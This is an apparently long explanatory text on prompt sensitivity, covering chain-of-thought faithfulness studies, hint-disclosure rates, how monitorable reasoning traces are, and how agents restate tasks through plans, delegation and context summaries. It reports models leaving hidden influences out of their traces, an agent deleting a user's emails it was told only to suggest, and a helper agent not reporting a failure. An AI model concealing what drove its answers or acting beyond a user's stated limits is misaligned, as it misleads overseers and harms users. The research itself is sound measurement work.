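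Suppose the trace behind the wrong answer contains the line "3 hours is 180 minutes, plus 50 minutes, which makes 230." This line shows that the model took 3.5 hours to mean 3 hours and 50 minutes, but not whether the word "convert" contributed to the mistake. In the earlier version of this example, the model misread the first wording in 10% of runs and the second in 30%, so single runs on the two wordings gave different answers 34% of the time. In 7 of every 34 such pairs, the model misread only the first wording, and a researcher with just those two traces would blame that wording even though the model misreads the second more often.

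Using traces to learn why two variants gave different answers therefore takes repeated runs of each variant, as it does with scores. The traces must also be faithful.

### Cause, mention and plausibility

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls reasoning faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Nobody can observe that process directly in a large model, so experiments test narrower properties, which are easy to confuse.

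| Property | Meaning | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A different trace would have led to a different answer | Cut, edit or resample the trace and see whether the answer changes |
| Mention | The text names the factor that changed the answer | Introduce a known factor and look for it in the trace |
| Plausibility | A reader finds the reasoning convincing | Ask people or a judge model to rate it |

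The trace with the misreading almost certainly caused the answer 230, but it doesn't contain the word "convert". Conversely, a model might mention a professor's suggestion in its trace only after reaching the same answer independently, in which case the suggestion probably made no difference. A tidy argument can also be plausible even if the model would have given the same answer without writing any reasoning.

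A trace's plausibility is its easiest property to judge, but it is the weakest evidence that the trace reports what the wording did, because readers partly judge the answer instead of the reasoning. Readers did this in the experiment by Park and colleagues.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes two ways a trace can affect an answer. The model may need the trace to solve the problem, or a mistake in the trace may lead the model to a wrong answer. A model that can solve a problem without a trace might still follow a mistake in its own trace.

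### The hint test

The standard test of mention works as follows:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)."
3. Keep the items whose answer moves to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the traces written with the hint mention it.

The first three steps are a prompt-sensitivity test. They compare two versions of a prompt that have the same correct answer and count answer flips. A hint differs from an ordinary rewording mainly in that it adds information and points to one option, so only flips to that option count. The fourth step uses the result to test faithfulness.

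Let H be the number of items that move to the hinted option and M the number of those whose traces mention the hint. Then

$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{M}{H}$$

Some of the H items would have moved anyway, through variation between runs. Their traces have no influence to disclose, so counting them makes the model look less faithful than it is. The usual correction assumes that chance moves spread evenly over the options. With n options, an answer that changes can go to the hinted option or to one of n − 2 others. If O items move to one of those others, about O/(n − 2) should have moved to the hinted option by chance, which gives

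$$\text{corrected disclosure rate} = \frac{M}{H - \dfrac{O}{n-2}}$$

Suppose a model answers 500 four-option questions with and without a hint. With the hint, 120 answers change to the hinted option and 40 change to one of the two remaining options. Sixty of the 120 traces mention the hint, so the raw rate is 50%. The 40 other changes average 20 per option, so about 20 of the 120 changes to the hinted option were due to chance. Excluding those 20 gives a corrected rate of 60/100 = 60%.

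Chance moves often aren't spread evenly across the options. If a model's answers vary between two options, its chance moves will mostly be between those two. The problem is worst when the hint is correct, because the test then uses only questions that the model got wrong, and it may get them right on a second attempt without the hint. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, an online report of a replication, found that the model answered about 41% of such questions correctly at least once when asked again without the hint. If chance caused 50 of the 120 moves in the example instead of 20, the corrected rate would be 60/70, or 86%.

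A better correction is to measure the noise floor by repeating the prompt without the hint and counting how often the answer changes to the option the hint would have named.

### Two early studies of prompted reasoning

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran tests of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, before reasoning models were common. They took questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and added features to the prompts that favoured one answer, such as solved examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. The models chose the favoured answer more often, but their chains of thought rarely mentioned the added feature.

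An online essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, describes this as a test of the simple view that the prompt determines the reasoning and the reasoning determines the answer. If the answer changes while the reasoning stays roughly the same, the prompt must also affect the answer in some other way. But the reasoning changed too, since the chains of thought contained a different explanation for the biased answer, as Lanham and colleagues note. The added feature could therefore have influenced the answer through those explanations, even though none of them mentioned it.

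Lanham and colleagues tested whether the chain of thought affects the answer, rather than whether it mentions what influenced the answer. They sampled 100 chains of thought per question from a model with 175 billion parameters, truncated each chain after each sentence in turn, and had the model answer from what remained. The chains averaged only four sentences. The table shows four of the eight tasks. Its last column gives roughly the chance that truncating the chain changes the answer, averaged over the truncation points.

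| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Chance that a cut changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
| MMLU | 68% | 71% | 0.12 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

The model relied on its reasoning when it couldn't do the task without it, and nearly ignored it on easy science questions. On LogiQA, reasoning changed answers without improving accuracy. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. In a separate test on addition problems, models also relied less on the reasoning when the sums were easier.

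Two other tests checked whether the model used the text in ways a reader couldn't see. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, so the extra computation alone didn't help. Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy about the same, so its exact wording didn't seem to carry hidden information. Reasoning models write much longer traces, so these percentages are weak evidence about them. The link between difficulty and reliance on the trace matters more, because it affects how much we can learn from traces on easy benchmarks.

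### How often reasoning models disclose a hint

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the hint test to models trained to reason, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used questions from MMLU and GPQA and six types of hint:

- the user's own guess at the answer
- a scripted earlier reply in which the model had already chosen the hinted option
- a black square beside the marked option, in the solved examples and in the question
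- an answer key in the question's metadata
- leaked code from the program that grades the answer
- a statement that the model has gained unauthorized access to the answer

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

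Reasoning models still disclose a cue's influence more often than ordinary models do. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that R1 described this influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's model without reasoning training.

Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions from the same two benchmarks. The five types of hint that added text moved the answer to the hinted option in 10,276 of 29,880 runs, or 34%. According to Claude Sonnet 4, which judged the traces, the models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had no clear relation to model size. Among the hint types, it was lowest for the model's supposed earlier answer (35.5%) and highest for the stolen answer key (79.4%). Young ran each question only once without a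 hint and didn't correct for chance, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* tests 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 series, with hints worded like those of Chen and colleagues. Anthropic had written that its recent Claude models hardly use such hints any more. In the replication, every model still followed them, though newer Claude models did so less than older ones. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints fairly often and rarely mentioned them.

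These results for new models call for caution. The newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models returned only a summary of their reasoning, so a mention may be missing because the summariser left it out. Also, an automated research system at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, ran most of the project, and the person in charge was about 85% confident in the project's basic conclusions.

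All 30 models disclosed wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 points. Dropping the questions that a model could sometimes solve unaided reduced the gap to 19 points, so chance explains only part of it. A model that follows a correct hint can often find a sound argument for the answer, and its trace may then contain that argument instead of the hint. If rewording works the same way, traces will be more useful for explaining why a variant made an answer wrong than why it made one right.

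### What counts as a mention

The published rates for DeepSeek-R1 differ so much that they can't all describe the same property.

| Study | What counted as disclosure | Rate for DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | A judge model found that the trace mentioned and used the hint | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | The model described the cue's influence on its answer | 59% |
| Young | Claude Sonnet 4 found that the answer depended on the hint | 75% |
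| Young | The trace contained a set phrase, or at least two of three judge models found that it relied on the hint | 95% |

The studies also used different hints and possibly different versions of R1, but the last two rows come from the same 1,193 traces. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) attributes much of the difference to whether disclosure means mentioning a hint or depending on it. Across the 12 models, the last row's method found disclosure in 97% of the traces that followed a professor's suggestion, while Claude Sonnet 4 found it in 54%. In 883 of those traces, only the last row's method found disclosure, and in two, only Sonnet did. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but Sonnet often judged that their argument didn't rest on the suggestion.

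The choice of method can also change which model looks most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by the phrase-and-panel method and seventh by Sonnet's judgments.

Judges differ even with the same instructions. In the 30-model replication, Claude 3 Opus found much less disclosure in R1's traces than Claude Opus 4.8 did, and its result was close to the figure from Chen and colleagues. One disputed trace concerned an 87-year-old patient who understood her condition and refused insulin. Leaked grading code pointed to seeking a court order for a guardian. R1's trace contained a long argument that she was competent and that letting her refuse seemed straightforward, but its answer was the court order. Opus 4.8 counted the trace as disclosing the hint, and Claude 3 Opus did not.

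A disclosure rate is therefore useful for comparing models or hints scored by the same judge, but not as an absolute measure of how far to trust a model's traces.

### Effects through a trace that never mentions the cause

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test does not distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. A trace must leave out most of a very large computation to fit it into a few lines of text. It may omit the hint and still contain steps that led to the answer.

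They separate the two routes by swapping traces between prompts. Let x be the prompt without the hint and r a trace written for it, and let x_h and r_h be the prompt and trace with the hint. If p(x, r) is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after prompt x and trace r, then

$$\text{direct effect} = E\left[p(x_h, r) - p(x, r)\right]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = E\left[p(x, r_h) - p(x, r)\right]$$

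Suppose the model gives the hinted answer 10% of the time with neither the hint nor the trace written under it. Adding only the hint raises this to 25%, and adding only the trace raises it to 50%. The hint's direct effect is 15 points and its indirect effect is 40, so most of its influence passes through the trace.

Zaman and Srivastava used only traces that didn't mention the hint. In three small models on three sets of questions, they found that a professor's suggestion had an indirect effect above zero, meaning that it influenced the answer through the trace. An answer key in the metadata influenced the answer mostly directly, while black squares beside an option did so mostly through the trace. A trace that doesn't mention a hint can therefore still help cause the answer. But the hint test keeps only traces that end in the hinted answer, and almost any trace that argues for an option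 will make that option more likely. If Zaman and Srivastava selected traces in a similar way, the indirect effects are partly due to that selection.

They also asked whether a hint that one trace omits would appear in another. They sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces following the hint mentions it. For the professor's suggestion, this chance reached nearly 90% for Gemma-3-4B at k = 16. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the silent traces were incomplete. However, if each trace has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is

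$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$$

whatever the reason for the other traces' silence. The curves for metadata and black squares stayed almost flat, which Zaman and Srivastava count against this simpler reading, but a chance close to zero per trace would also give a flat curve. Their judge model was weak as well. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of those that existed, though the results of their other tests held when they kept only traces without any of the hint's words.

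For prompt sensitivity, the swap is more useful than the count of mentions because it works even when no one can name the cause. The evaluator can replace the hinted prompt with a second wording and the hinted option with the right answer. The indirect effect is then the part of the change in accuracy that occurs through the trace.

### Causes that a trace cannot name

A hint is unusually easy for a model to mention because it is a separate piece of text that names an option and can be described in a few words. Most prompt variants contain nothing so easy to describe. In the experiment by Sclar and colleagues, two colons in the prompt eliminated most of a model's accuracy, but there was no reason for the model to mention them.

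The model also receives only one of the wordings in any run. To report that it answered B because the prompt used "lacks" instead of "excludes", it would need information about how it would have answered a prompt it never received. Questionnaire respondents have the same difficulty, because someone who sees one version can't say how the other would have changed their answer. A trace that doesn't mention the effect of a comma or a synonym therefore isn't necessarily deceptive, and the disclosure rate for such changes would probably be close to zero for every model.

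One condition in Young's experiments comes close to a pure prompt variant. It adds no text and only reorders the options so that a chosen wrong answer comes first. The answer switched to that option in 186 of 5,976 runs (3.1%). Chance could explain all of these switches. If asking again in the original order changed 9% of answers, spread evenly over the three other options, about 3% of answers would switch to the chosen one.

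*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched for keywords in the traces and in the visible answers. When the options had been reordered, about 38% of the cases had no relevant keyword in either place, compared with 11.8% over all six types of hint. The other 62% may not be real disclosures either, because the keywords for this condition, "pattern" and "sequence", would also match a biology question about a DNA sequence. The model never saw the original order, so it could not have reported the change in its trace.

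The same search shows that people who read only the final answer would miss many of the keywords. Across all six types of hint, 55.4% of cases had a keyword in the trace but not in the answer, and only 0.5% had one in the answer alone. Part of this gap is due to length, since a trace of thousands of words has many more chances to contain a keyword.

A trace can still show what a wording did without mentioning the wording. The line "plus 50 minutes" reveals the misreading, and a researcher can count how often it appears under each variant. The résumé experiment by Macar and colleagues worked this way. It compared many traces written for each name, so its evidence didn't depend on any trace stating that the name mattered.

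### When the model can't answer without the trace

The main objection to the hint results is that most of the hints are too easy to use. A model can adopt "the answer is (C)" in a single step and doesn't need to write about it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, studied clues to questions that the models couldn't otherwise answer. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) summarises the August finding that when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the chain almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that use.

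For example, a clue might state that the position of the right option is the remainder when 17 × 23 is divided by 4. The product is 391 and the remainder is 3, so the answer is the third option. If the numbers are large enough that the model has to write out the calculation, anyone reading the trace will see it using the clue.

METR's condition is about the difficulty of the clue, not the question. A graduate-level physics problem with the answer key attached is a hard question with an easy clue, so the finding is no reason to expect a model to disclose that it used the key. A change of wording is like an easy clue, because a comma can change the probabilities the model computes for its next tokens without the model reasoning about the comma.

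If a model misreads a problem that it can solve only by writing out its reasoning, it has to work from the misread version in its trace, so the wrong quantity or goal should be visible there. METR's finding therefore supports reading traces to learn what the model did differently under a second wording, but not expecting them to explain why the wording had that effect.

Even this limited use of traces depends on the item. A strong model may settle on 210 minutes before it writes anything, and its trace would then be a poor guide to any effect of the wording. Lanham and colleagues found that models relied least on their reasoning where accuracy was already high, so traces are least suitable for explaining flips on benchmarks where scores are near the ceiling. Traces may also be a poor guide to refusals, which Ri and colleagues could often predict from the model's internal state at the first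 token of the trace.

Rodionov and colleagues found that irrelevant text made models check their work less and produce shorter traces. A skipped check is harder to spot than a mistake because nothing in the trace shows that it was skipped. A researcher would notice it only by comparing the amount of checking across many traces.

Reading traces may also become less reliable with newer models. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's traces were substantially less monitorable than those of earlier models (The Stack, *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*).

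Where traces do show the misreading, a person could read enough of them to detect a large difference between wordings. With 30 traces for each wording of the 3.5-hour question, the difference between misreading rates of 10% and 30% has a standard error of about 10 points, so it would be only just detectable. Distinguishing 10% from 15% with the same confidence would take roughly 350 traces of each wording. A program or a judge model would then have to read them, and its errors would affect the comparison.

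## How agents rewrite the task during a run

An agent restates the task in its plans, search queries, summaries and instructions to other agents, and its later steps work from those texts. A misreading can therefore affect many steps, whereas a reasoning model that misreads a question gets one answer wrong. Some of the agent's later steps never receive the user's own words, so the wording that an evaluator varies may disappear early in the run.

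### One request, restated five times

Suppose a user writes, "Find three hotels near the conference centre in Lisbon for 12–15 May, under €150 a night. Don't book anything until I've chosen." The table shows an invented run of this task.

| Where the agent restates the task | What it writes | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Find a hotel within walking distance of the conference centre, €150 maximum. Ask before booking. | "Near" became "walking distance", and three hotels became one |
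| Search query | cheap hotels Lisbon conference centre May | The exact dates and the price limit are missing |
| Instruction to a helper agent | Find the price of a double room at Hotel Aurora, 12–15 May. | The agent added "double" and left out the ban on booking |
| Notes | Aurora: €140, breakfast included. | A guess about breakfast became a fact |
| Summary when the context is full | Goal: hotel near the conference centre under €150. Aurora fits. Next step: book it. | The ban on booking is missing, and the agent's own choice became an instruction |

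Some of these changes are harmless. A search query has to be short, but the agent can still check the dates and prices of the hotels it finds. The risk depends largely on whether the agent still has the original request at later steps. The main agent has it in context when it writes the plan and the queries. The helper agent has only its instruction, and the main agent may have only the summary once the context has been summarized, so neither can tell that a condition is missing.

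### Search queries and instructions to helpers

*Rephrase and Respond* (2023), an early method, had models restate a question before answering it. Agents also restate tasks when a search engine or another agent needs the request in a different form.

Changing a single word in a search query can change the results an agent gets. *RE-Searcher* (2025) describes a test that replaces, adds or deletes one keyword in a query the agent wrote, then compares embeddings of the results from the original and edited queries. This detects a general change of topic, but the embeddings could remain similar even if the only page with the answer disappeared from the results.

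An agent that delegates to a helper has to restate the task if the helper starts with an empty context. The harness in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that delegate, requires every prompt to a helper to be self-contained, so the main agent has to decide which parts of the request the helper needs.

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) measured how delegation affects accuracy. Each task asked for several facts, such as the release years of five books. In one setup, a single agent searched the web itself. In another, a main agent without web access wrote instructions for helpers that could search the web, and it received only their final answers. The main agent and its helpers always used the same model.

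A single agent and one that delegated to a helper both averaged 77% accuracy on facts from before the models' training cutoffs, across four models and four sets of questions. On more recent facts, the single agent averaged 75% and the delegating agent 66%. One cause of the gap was that main agents put incorrect details in their instructions to helpers. For example, when a task included the book *The Calamity Club*, a main agent told its helper to look for a film or short film with that title. The prompt that Stojanovska and colleagues quote asks only for the release year of "each of the following", so the agent may have filled a gap in the request rather than changed something the user had stated.

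The 9-point gap has other causes. One helper couldn't open a web page and didn't report the failure, so the main agent kept sending it similar requests. Another main agent rejected a helper's answer, relying instead on its own memory of the publication date. The accuracy figures alone don't show how much of the loss came from rewriting the task.

### Summaries when the context is full

A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once. When an agent's history approaches that limit, many harnesses ask a model to summarize it, then replace the history with the summary. This is called compaction.

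*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that, after compaction, an agent can't distinguish a plan it wrote from a fact it learned from its environment. The paper also surveys 29 summary prompts and finds that most include instructions to record decisions and next steps, which encourages lines such as "Next step: book it".

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, showed how an agent can cause harm when it loses a condition of its task. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its context was compacted, but in 30 of them it deleted emails afterwards in response to a message such as "continue".

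The summary kept the condition in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). Restating the condition after compaction lowered the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In at least one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, which may explain why restating the condition didn't prevent all deletions.

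The wording of a condition affected whether summaries kept it. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues placed one of 15 conditions at the start of a long record of tool use and had gpt-oss-120b summarize the record. The table shows how often the summary kept the condition with two summary prompts, one from the Pi harness and one from Anthropic.

| Wording | Kept, Pi prompt | Kept, Anthropic prompt |
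|---|---|---|
| The condition alone | 24.4% | 9.1% |
| With "This is an important constraint" | 38.3% | 22.0% |
| With "For the rest of this session" | 36.3% | 18.5% |
| With both phrases | 37.1% | 24.1% |

Calling a condition important adds emphasis but doesn't change what it requires, so the second row is close to a true prompt variant. The third row is less clear, because "for the rest of this session" also specifies how long the condition applies. The harness's summary prompt mattered about as much as the user's wording, so an evaluator who varies only the user's request would miss its effect.

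Each record joined about seven separate tasks on similar topics, so a condition given at the start may have looked out of date by the time the summary was written. But retention was also low for conditions taken from real programming issues, of which no summarizer kept more than 28.6%. Wang and colleagues preserved over 90% of conditions by using a small model to extract them from each user message and having the harness attach them to the summary.

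Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested more capable models in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. In one benchmark, an agent must rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. Although the summary prompt asked for constraints, summaries omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules with GPT-5.3-Codex, 1.76 with GPT-5.4 and 0.51 with Claude Opus 4.6. The average number of missing rules rose from 0.92 at the first compaction to 2.65 at the thirtieth. Some of that rise could come from GPT models making up a larger share of the later compactions, since they omitted more rules and could average as many as 28 compactions per run.

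They also examined 269 instructions from real coding sessions. The summaries lost 6% of instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Overall, 81% survived, compared with an average of 17% in the controlled tests by Wang and colleagues. Part of the gap comes from what the studies count, since many of the surviving instructions describe the task itself. But 64% of instructions about how to work also survived, so the stronger models or more natural conversations probably helped too.

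Benchmark scores can fail to show these losses. When Salle and colleagues made compaction more frequent, scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. These agents could recover most of what they needed by rereading their files, but not the rules, which existed only in the prompt. A test that scores only the finished program could therefore miss a large effect of wording on whether the agent follows the rules.

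### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) compares two ways of carrying information through a run. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that an agent must work out by playing. In the standard harness, the model chooses which notes to keep. The other harness uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long histories.

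| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores were 62.7% and 99.9%, but they come from different effort settings. The gap was 36 points when both used maximum effort and 45 points when both used high effort. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so small differences within a column may be noise. The gap between the columns is large at all six settings and almost certainly real.

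This is strong evidence that the information a harness carries between steps can greatly change an agent's score, but weak evidence about prompt sensitivity, because ARC Prize didn't reword anything. The games also come without explicit instructions, so the agent had hardly any user request to restate and mostly had to preserve its own understanding of each game.

The comparison also doesn't show whether a summary is better than the model's own notes, because OpenAI's system makes summaries and also preserves reasoning. If "none" in the last row means that hidden reasoning was off, there was no reasoning to preserve, and the rise from 35.2% to 96.7% must come mainly from how the harness kept the rest of the history. In the standard harness, "none" also scored higher than low effort, possibly because a model without hidden reasoning puts more of its thinking into notes that it can reread.

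OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar improvement for an earlier model. The official harness deleted the model's hidden reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted the history instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI changed both settings together and has an interest in making its own system look good, but ARC Prize's later tests support the general result.

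### Ambiguous requests

An agent can give different answers to two wordings of a request because the request has more than one reasonable reading. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) calls a prompt underspecified if it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours are possible. In the hotel request, "near" could mean a ten-minute walk or a short metro ride. Changing "near" to "close to" might switch the agent from one reading to the other, and a benchmark that accepts only one reading would mark the other as a failure.

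*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) identifies underspecification as a main cause of prompt sensitivity, though on a much simpler kind of task. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested how underspecification affects agents that operate a desktop computer. They ran each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, three times with the original instruction and three times with a clarified one. A separate feedback system then reviewed the earlier runs, and the researchers used its feedback to produce a plan that guided the next set. They repeated this process once. Each cell below gives the average success rate, followed by the share of tasks solved in all three runs.

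| Model | Original | Clarified | Clarified, one round of guidance | Clarified, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6%, 45.4% | 68.1%, 57.6% | 71.0%, 61.8% | 72.5%, 65.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2%, 61.2% | 73.1%, 67.3% | 71.3%, 63.2% | 73.0%, 66.2% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8%, 35.7% | 55.5%, 38.2% | 56.7%, 43.5% | 56.3%, 42.4% |

Clarifying the instructions helped all three models, but the clarified instructions aren't prompt variants, because they contain information that the originals lacked. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used the benchmark's scoring program to make the success criteria explicit. The results are good evidence that ambiguity causes failures on this benchmark, but they don't show how the agents would respond to a paraphrase.

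Much of the variation between runs remained after clarification. For GPT-5, the gap between the two figures in each cell fell only from 12 points to 10.5. For Kimi, it rose from 15 points to 17, which suggests that clarification helped it solve more tasks but didn't make it more consistent.

Guidance from earlier runs helped GPT-5 most, while Claude did slightly worse with it. Claude often solves tasks by writing code, and the researchers suspect that their feedback system missed some of the effects of that code. The guidance also relied on knowing which earlier runs had succeeded, and an agent in ordinary use may not have that information.

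In a separate test of three open models with deterministic token sampling, the agent wrote one plan from the instruction and reused it in every run. Compared with deterministic sampling alone, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 16.6% to 21.9% for Qwen and from 18.0% to 18.8% for OpenCUA, but fell from 20.5% to 16.9% for UI-TARS. Deterministic sampling probably made the plans similar anyway, so a fixed plan with ordinary sampling would have been a better test of whether agents are unreliable because their plans differ between runs.

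An evaluator could separate ambiguity from sensitivity to wording by paraphrasing both the original request and a clarified version. Each paraphrase must keep the meaning of the version it rewords. *AgentDiff* (2026), for instance, uses a judge model to check that a paraphrase has the same correct answer. If the effect of paraphrasing disappears once the request is clear, the paraphrases of the original probably led the agent to different reasonable readings. If the effect remains, the agent is sensitive to the wording itself.

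### Testing whether restatements converge

An evaluator varies the first prompt, but in later steps the agent responds to text it wrote itself, including its own restatement of the task. A difference in wording between two prompts may stop affecting the agent's behaviour if it restates the task the same way for both. Its behaviour may also vary widely between runs of the same prompt if it restates the task differently each time.

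If a summary replaces an agent's whole history during compaction, including the original request, the request's wording can affect the rest of the run only through that summary and what the agent has already done. Two runs with the same summary, files and harness then have the same chances of success, even if they began with different wordings.

An evaluator can test for convergence by running each variant several times and collecting the restatements from a fixed point, such as the first plan or the first summary. A person or judge model then records the important details in each text without being told which variant produced it. For the hotel request, these could be the number of hotels, the meaning of "near" and whether the ban on booking is still included. Comparing embeddings is less suitable because summaries with and without the ban may have very similar embeddings.

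The earlier correction for answer flips also works for restatements if we count disagreements about a detail instead of changed answers. The table gives three invented results for the ban on booking.

| Result | Kept, wording 1 | Kept, wording 2 | Disagreement between wordings | Average noise floor | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wordings converge | 95% | 95% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 0 |
| Each wording produces several restatements | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
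| The wording changes the restatement | 90% | 40% | 58% | 33% | 25% |

If each wording were run only once, the second agent's results would differ between wordings half the time, and it would look sensitive to wording. Repeated runs show that the wording has no effect on whether it keeps the ban. This pattern may be common in long runs, since *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that the length and content of summaries become harder to predict as the context grows.

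Restatements can converge and still be wrong. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted all three rules against cheating in 80% of its summaries. After such a summary, rewording the rules could hardly affect the model's behaviour, so it would look robust because the rules were missing.

Repeated restatements can also move further from the original. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) passed texts through chains of translations and found that small changes in phrasing and fact accumulated. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) found that texts passed repeatedly between models can become more alike in properties such as toxicity. Two wordings of a request might therefore converge over several summaries while both lose details. Neither study used agents working on a task, where files and tool results can correct some errors.

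For product recommendations, the final answers often don't converge. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI and Anthropic models with web search. Overlap, the number of brands in both answers divided by the number in either, averaged 0.29 for simple rewordings of a question and 0.50 to 0.61 for repeated runs of the same prompt. More reasoning effort changed either figure by at most 0.05.

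The true effect of wording may be smaller than this gap suggests. The repeated runs used a separate set of 50 prompts, and some rewordings changed how many products the user seemed to want, for example from one in "Recommend a CRM" (customer-management software) to several in "what are the best CRMs?" If one answer names one brand and another names five, their overlap can be at most 0.2. Jack and colleagues also didn't compare the search queries, so it is unclear whether the wording affected the searches or only the final choice.

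To test whether a restatement changes the outcome, an evaluator can continue the run several times from restatements produced under each wording. The earlier formula for the first word of a trace then gives the size of the effect, if the word is replaced with the type of restatement, such as a summary with or without a condition.

With the same model and summary prompt, calling a condition important raised the rate at which it survived summarization from 24.4% to 38.3%. In the email experiment, the agent deleted emails in 37% of sessions without the condition and 8% with it. If both results held in the same setting and the condition caused the whole difference in deletions, a rough estimate is that calling it important would reduce unauthorized deletions by 0.139 × 29, or about 4 percentage points.

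An evaluator would need roughly 1,000 runs of each wording to detect that 4-point change at two standard errors from the deletions alone, but only about 90 to detect the 14-point change in the summaries. Comparing restatements can therefore reveal an effect of wording with far fewer runs, provided the evaluator knows which details to look for.

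## Measuring the effect of wording on agents

Agent benchmarks usually score a run by its result, such as whether the agent's code passes a set of tests. An evaluator can reword the task and compare results, just as with single questions. But an agent's results vary a lot between identical runs, and the average score hides much of that variation. An agent may also take different steps to the same result under two wordings, and this difference is visible only in the trajectory.

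### Success in one run, any run and every run

Let p_i be the chance that an agent completes task i in a single run. For N tasks and k independent runs of each, three measures of success are common:

$$\text{average success} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1 - (1 - p_i)^k\right]$$

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^k$$

The usual score is the average success rate, often called pass@1. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task, its pass@5 is 1 − 0.2⁵ and its pass^5 is 0.8⁵. The table compares this agent with one that has the same average but whose result on each task never varies.

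| Agent | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in 80% of runs on every task | 80% | 99.97% | 32.8% |
| Always completes 80% of the tasks, never the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A developer who can check the results and try again may care most about pass@k. If the agent gets only one attempt per customer, pass^k is more informative.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, estimate these measures from m runs of each task. If c_i of the runs succeed, the estimate of pass^k is

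$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

which is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. With eight successes in ten runs and k = 5, it gives 56/252, or 22%. Raising the observed rate to the fifth power would give 33%, but that method overestimates pass^k on average, because a lucky high rate raises the result more than an unlucky low rate reduces it.

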